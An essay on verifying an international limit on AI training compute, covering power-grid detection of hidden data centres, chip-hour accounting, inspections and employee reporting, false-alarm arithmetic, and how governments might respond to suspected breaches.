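Power companies already look for unusual loads. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at up to 4,000 sites that each drew about as much power as 16 chips. The power company compared the electricity entering parts of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This is good evidence that a power company can find small loads, but the method only detects power that nobody has paid for, so it would miss a covert training site that paid its bill.

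It could also hide behind the meter of a factory or hospital that uses at least five times as much power. Parshall calculates that in many scenarios, it would take about 30,000 inspections to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site in such a network, roughly as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make in a year.

All of this describes the United States, and Parshall is mainly concerned with private groups hiding from their own government. A government hiding its own project could change the records or build a separate power plant. State-owned companies run China's grid, so Chinese officials could use these methods to police Chinese firms, but American officials would have to trust the data China gave them. The US government would find it harder to falsify the records of hundreds of American power companies, many of them private, without someone revealing it.

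### Checking what the chips did

Once monitors know where the chips are, they can try to account for the chips' time. The check would go roughly like this:

1. The data centre's operator declares each job and the chip-hours it used.
2. Devices at the edge of the data centre record a hash and a time for all the data going in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes this step. If the operator later lies about a job, the declared work will not match the hashes.
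3. Inspectors pick random pieces of the declared jobs and run them again in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results.
4. Sensors measure the chips' power use, and inspectors compare the total with the declared work.

Small errors matter greatly at this scale. If a country has two million registered chips and can account for 95 percent of their time, the missing 5 percent equals 100,000 chips working constantly. If engineers could combine that time, they could finish a run at the limit in about five months. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside a chip are imprecise and recommend them for cases where a small undeclared share would not be a serious concern.

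Security features inside the chips could give better records, but the monitors would have to trust the chips. Baker and colleagues describe a poor track record for such features. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certificate. If the features in existing chips proved too weak, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices are easier to secure and could be added to chips already in use, but close monitoring might require one device for every chip.

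Scher and Thiergart prefer a cruder method for the near term, in which inspectors would limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange updates fast enough for ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors would need to see the cables and networking equipment but none of the code. The limits would hinder legitimate work with images and video, and better distributed training could make them less effective.

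### Inspectors and employees

Inspectors also need access to undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this right (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). One likely reason is that a government looks foolish if it demands an inspection and finds nothing. An AI agreement could avoid this by making some short-notice inspections routine, so that asking for one would not amount to an accusation.

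Employees could suggest where inspectors should look if they had a safe way to do so. Encrypted messages do little to protect someone whose government may be watching the room and the computer. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to send relevant employees regularly to an office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company could not tell who had reported something. Employees could also read the company's declarations there and say in private whether they matched the work they knew about.

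This is probably the best substitute for a free press, but a weak one. A government could give the secret work to a few loyal people and coach everyone else. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, but Baker and colleagues warn that such teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, assumes that governments would sign only if concern about AI were widespread, and some employees would therefore come forward. But a Chinese engineer could share that concern and still be too afraid of prison to report anything.

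### What compute checks miss

Even a perfect count of large training runs would not show how armies later use the models. Adapting a finished model to military work takes far less computing than training it, so a PLA unit could adapt a DeepSeek model without coming near the limit.

Checks on chips miss small models too. Scher cites research which found that developers had made about half of the technical advances behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. A register of data-centre chips would also leave out the Nvidia module in Russia's V2U drone, which may be all the drone needs to recognise a target.

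The limit also becomes outdated. Better methods let companies train an equally capable model with less computing power, and Daley points out that a model can gain abilities after training if it uses more computing power for each answer. Governments would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would extend it to smaller sites that are harder to find. The agreement is still worth having as a warning about the largest models, but it could not replace limits on what armed forces do with AI.

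### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, explains why being able to check more often does not lead rivals to sign more agreements. Inspection can reveal a country's weaknesses as well as its compliance, so the effect of a new technology depends partly on whether the inspected country can control what the technology collects and prove that the control works. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control.

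Human inspectors can gather intelligence while they check compliance, as American and Soviet inspection teams routinely did. The host can choose their route and take away their notes, but cannot stop them from looking around or make them forget what they see. Satellites don't create this problem, because countries photograph each other from orbit with or without a treaty.

Vaynman studied four technologies and expected only AI to make agreements less likely overall. AI would help monitors process their data faster, but the inspected country could not know what else a secret algorithm might find in that data. To reassure it, the monitoring country would have to reveal how the algorithm worked. This was a forecast, but it has become more convincing because AI has improved rapidly since 2021.

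#### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. Suppose China considers handing over monthly totals of its chip use. American analysts could learn only a little from them today, but in five years better software might combine them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments and how often its data centres fail. Chinese officials foresee this and offer quarterly totals instead.

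The Americans now have less evidence. Senators who dislike the agreement describe an undeclared run that would fit between two reports, and demand daily records before they will vote for the agreement. Daily records would reveal more, so the Chinese officials become more worried about spying than they were at the start.

Talks could plausibly fail this way, but no two governments have yet negotiated checks like these, so nobody has seen the loop happen with AI. The United States and the Soviet Union also overcame similar fears to agree on their 1987 missile treaty.

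#### Filterability

Daley's remedy is to design monitoring that shows whether a country is complying without revealing its other secrets. He calls this filterability. The inspected country must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, because their promise to ignore what they should not see is not enough.

The trusted data centre that Baker and colleagues describe could do some of this. Inspectors would supply and operate the computers, so they could trust the results. The inspected country would guard the outside of the building and control everything that left it. A company's code and records could go in, but only a short answer could come out, such as whether the company had declared every run above the limit. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so nobody could use the answers to smuggle out a large model, which can fill terabytes.

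Filtering is easiest when the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the inspectors will want to know which run, where and how large, and each answer will reveal more. Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal something sensitive together, so Daley wants experts to test what repeated questions reveal when combined with other data. He cites research that reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, but acknowledges that nobody has shown filtering would work throughout an agreement while a hostile government tries to defeat the filter. Filtering also doesn't limit what spies and satellites collect separately.

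### How many alarms are real

A check can catch most breaches and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose monitors examine 200 data centres, two of which are hiding undeclared runs. The check detects 90 percent of breaches, about the rate at which nuclear safeguards are meant to detect significant diversions of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). It also wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites.

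On average the check will flag 1.8 of the two guilty sites and 9.9 of the 198 innocent ones. That makes about 12 alarms, and only 15 percent of them are real. An official who heard that the check was "90 percent accurate" could easily assume that a flagged site was 90 percent likely to be cheating.

A second check of the flagged sites helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first.

| | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
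|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| Second check, equally accurate and fully independent | 1.6 | 0.5 | 77% |
| Second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 1.6 | 5.2 | 24% |

Requiring two alarms also lowers the chance of catching a given breach, from 90 to 81 percent. Independent checks are also hard to find. If a cold-storage warehouse looks suspicious in the power company's records because it runs its cooling all night, a sensor on the building's own meter will flag it too. Re-running a declared job or interviewing an employee would be a better second check, since a constant electricity load would not affect the result of either.

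The number of sites in breach matters as much as the quality of the check. If 20 of the 200 sites were in breach, two-thirds of the first alarms would be real. Two officials can therefore agree on everything about the instrument but disagree about how likely an alarm is to be real, because one thinks the rival cheats constantly and the other thinks it rarely does. Both should state how common they thought cheating was before the alarm.

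False-alarm rates can also be very uncertain. In a sample of 796 American buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, Parshall found six whose electricity use was as steady as a training site's. If the same share held for all 492,000 American buildings of that size, about 3,700 innocent ones would look suspicious. Under a national model of the same buildings, fewer than ten would. Inspectors would need to know which figure was closer to the truth before deciding how seriously to take a flagged building.

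### How much doubt is acceptable

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government had based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a calculation about instruments. They did not resolve the disagreement, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

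Following the verification historian Nancy Gallagher, Daley argues that technical evidence can narrow the dispute over what counts as adequate verification but cannot end it. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. This was a real possibility, but supporters answered that digging the cavity in secret would be very difficult. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither could show how much risk was acceptable.

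Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly point to a hidden cluster of 16 chips as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. One possible answer comes from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who said in 1988 that verification was effective if it would reveal a militarily significant breach in time to respond and deny the cheat any benefit. Under that standard, a hidden cluster matters only if it belongs to a network large enough for a major run.

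The two governments should decide before signing how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to find, how reliably and how fast. They could first test the methods together. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. Daley thinks they would need to develop and test methods for AI much faster, since the technology would have changed completely in twenty years.

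### Unequal accusations

Counts of breaches can mislead in the same way as counts of contracts. If each country committed ten minor breaches of the agreement, outsiders might learn of six by the United States and one by China. China could then accuse the United States of cheating six times as often as China, and cite newspaper articles and court papers to prove each case.

Open records also lead to more mistaken accusations. The document in which OpenAI seemed to accept "minimal refusal rates" may have been only a draft. If a treaty had banned such terms, a Chinese official could reasonably have called the document a breach, and OpenAI's denial would not have settled the matter. A Chinese draft with the same wording would probably never have become public.

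Counting accusations is therefore a poor way to compare compliance. It is better to judge how serious each breach is and how likely a similar one in the other country would be to become public. An American company that fails to declare one run and admits it when questioned by Congress has broken the agreement, but the admission is also some evidence that the American system corrects mistakes. American officials should not take that argument too far, because a serious breach is no less serious when a newspaper reveals it.

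#### Evidence that cannot be shown

The best evidence against a closed country often comes from an intercepted call or a human source. If the accusing government publishes it, the other side may find the source or change its codes. Vaynman reports that, according to Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, this risk sometimes leads governments to keep quiet about breaches they have detected. Silence from Washington would therefore not prove that American officials believed China was complying.

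If the government does make the accusation but withholds the evidence, other countries have to take its word. Vaynman says such claims have the flavour of "just trust us". The State Department's accusation against DeepSeek and the classified annex to the House committees' report both have this problem.

Publishing intelligence works best when the method used to collect it is already largely known. In October 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council spy-plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Soviets had shot down the same type of plane two years earlier, so the pictures revealed little about how the Americans had taken them. But published intelligence can be wrong. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the Council intercepted conversations and showed it satellite pictures as evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out not to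 exist.

Commercial satellite images can sometimes replace evidence from a secret source. If a spy reveals an undeclared data centre, the accusing government can publish a commercial image of the building and its cooling equipment without mentioning the spy. This would not work for a secret job inside a declared data centre, since the building would look the same with or without it.

A government can also show its evidence privately to an international body. In February 1993, American officials gave the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency a closed briefing with satellite pictures of a North Korean site where they suspected nuclear waste was hidden. The board then demanded an inspection. The pictures only had to justify a visit, not prove North Korea guilty, and secret intelligence about AI could be used in the same way. If inspectors then found undeclared chips, they would have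 evidence they could make public.

### What happens after detection

North Korea refused the inspection and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The strategist Fred Iklé had argued in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?*, that a government considering a breach worries less about whether others will find out than about what they will do. In the 1930s Britain and France knew that Germany was rearming in violation of the Treaty of Versailles but did very little.

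Research on AI agreements has concentrated on detection. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify a response to a breach. Baker and colleagues treat penalties mostly as a separate subject, but they suggest responses to ambiguous evidence, in order of severity: asking for an explanation, investigating the site more closely, demanding more intrusive checks, asking the country to switch off some of its data centres while inspectors look, and imposing a partial penalty.

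How far to go should depend on how likely the breach is and how much harm a mistake would do. A response is worthwhile if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the breach is real, B is the harm the response would prevent if it is, and C is the harm the response would do if there was no breach. Asking for an explanation does little harm. If B is 1 and C is 0.05, a government should ask whenever p is above about 5 percent, so a single alarm with a 15 percent chance of being real is enough. Suspending the agreement over a false alarm could restart an arms race. If B is 10 and C is 30, p must be above 75 percent, and even two independent alarms in the earlier example would barely justify suspension. These values are invented, but officials who disagree about a response can use the formula to find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about the harms.

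Investigating a suspected breach quickly matters more for AI than for most weapons. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the breach until 1989, when they agreed to take it down. The Americans had time to keep arguing because the radar was unfinished and could not move. But a government that has finished training a model can copy it within hours, and nobody could later prove that every copy was gone. If a training run takes five months, a six-month investigation would end too late to stop it. The agreement should therefore set deadlines in days or weeks for an explanation and a visit.

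Daley also wants the two governments to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. His examples include extra inspections and the suspension of access to each other's markets. The most obvious penalty, stopping one's own declarations, would be a weak one for the United States to impose. China could still learn about many of the large American runs from newspapers, permits and company filings, but it could hide most of its own if it stopped declaring them. Washington would need a penalty that deprives China of something it cannot get from American publications, such as access to advanced chips.
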